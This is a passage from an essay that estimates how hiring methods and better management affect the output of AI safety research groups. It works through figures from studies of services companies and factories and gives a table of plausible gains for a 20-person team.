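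Coefficient Giving grades anonymised work tests and then interviews the best candidates, which fits this evidence fairly well. A chat at a conference is closer to an unstructured interview. Sackett and colleagues give no figure for personal recommendations, on which many AI safety employers rely. A recommendation may be more informative than any interview if it comes from a colleague who has worked with the candidate for a year, but it may be worth very little if it is based on a friend's general impression.

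Sackett and colleagues warn that job knowledge tests don't suit jobs where people learn what they need to know after they start. An employer willing to teach AI safety should therefore not use a test of AI safety knowledge to reject people from outside the field.

The invented employer had 30 applicants with experience of running a growing organisation, only three of whom also knew AI safety. With structured interviews, the best scorer of the 30 would be expected to perform about half a standard deviation better than the best scorer of the three, leaving aside any advantage from context. (Someone one standard deviation above average is better than about 84 per cent of people.) At the services company, a boss one standard deviation better raised a team's output by about 5 per cent, or 4 per cent after adjusting for a team of 20. Insisting on context would therefore reduce the output of a group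 of 20 by roughly 2 per cent. It would be worth doing only if an outsider's mistakes and training reduced output by more than that. The training alone, at 65 hours of a colleague's time, would reduce it by less than 0.2 per cent.

The same method gives a rough value for hiring the first choice instead of the runner-up. If 200 people have structured interviews, the top scorer will turn out better than the runner-up only about 54 per cent of the time. The expected difference is about 0.6 per cent of the output of a 20-person group, or $34,000 a year if that output is worth $6 million. If only three people apply, the expected difference is about 1.4 per cent, or $86,000. Both figures are below the 2 per cent assumed in the earlier COO example. They could be too low, because applicants may differ from one another more than the bosses the services company had already chosen and kept.

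### What a group of 20 could gain

The table gives rough estimates of how much a group of 20 could gain from better management. The gains partly overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total.

| Change | Plausible gain in yearly output | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A very good manager replaces a typical one | About 5% | Services company, adjusted for team size |
| A very good manager replaces a poor one | About 10% | Services company, adjusted for team size |
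| Fewer people leave because of a better manager | Up to 5% | Technology company, with an assumed cost per departure |
| Researchers spend 95% of their time on research instead of 85% | Up to 12% | Arithmetic |
| A badly run group adopts basic management practices | 10–20% | Textile plants and the estimate for teams with no boss |

In a group of 20, another average researcher would add 5 per cent to output. If the group is disorganised, its first competent manager could easily add more than that, but a second or third manager in a group that already runs well probably couldn't.

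None of this evidence supports the claim that one manager permanently raises the output of 20 existing researchers by 50 per cent, which would be like adding ten researchers. A larger gain is possible for a short time if a group has stopped working, for example because it can't pay its staff. The table also leaves out any additional researchers a manager makes it possible to hire.

These studies are hard to apply to AI safety mainly because factories and service companies know what they want more of, while a safety group may not learn for years whether its papers helped. Choosing the right projects could therefore matter more than working faster. Suppose a group has ten equally large projects, six of them useful and four worthless. A manager who moves the staff of one worthless project to a seventh useful one raises the value of the group's work by 17 per cent, more than a very good boss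 added at the services company. Mistakenly replacing a useful project with a worthless one lowers it by the same amount. None of these studies measured how often managers make such choices correctly.
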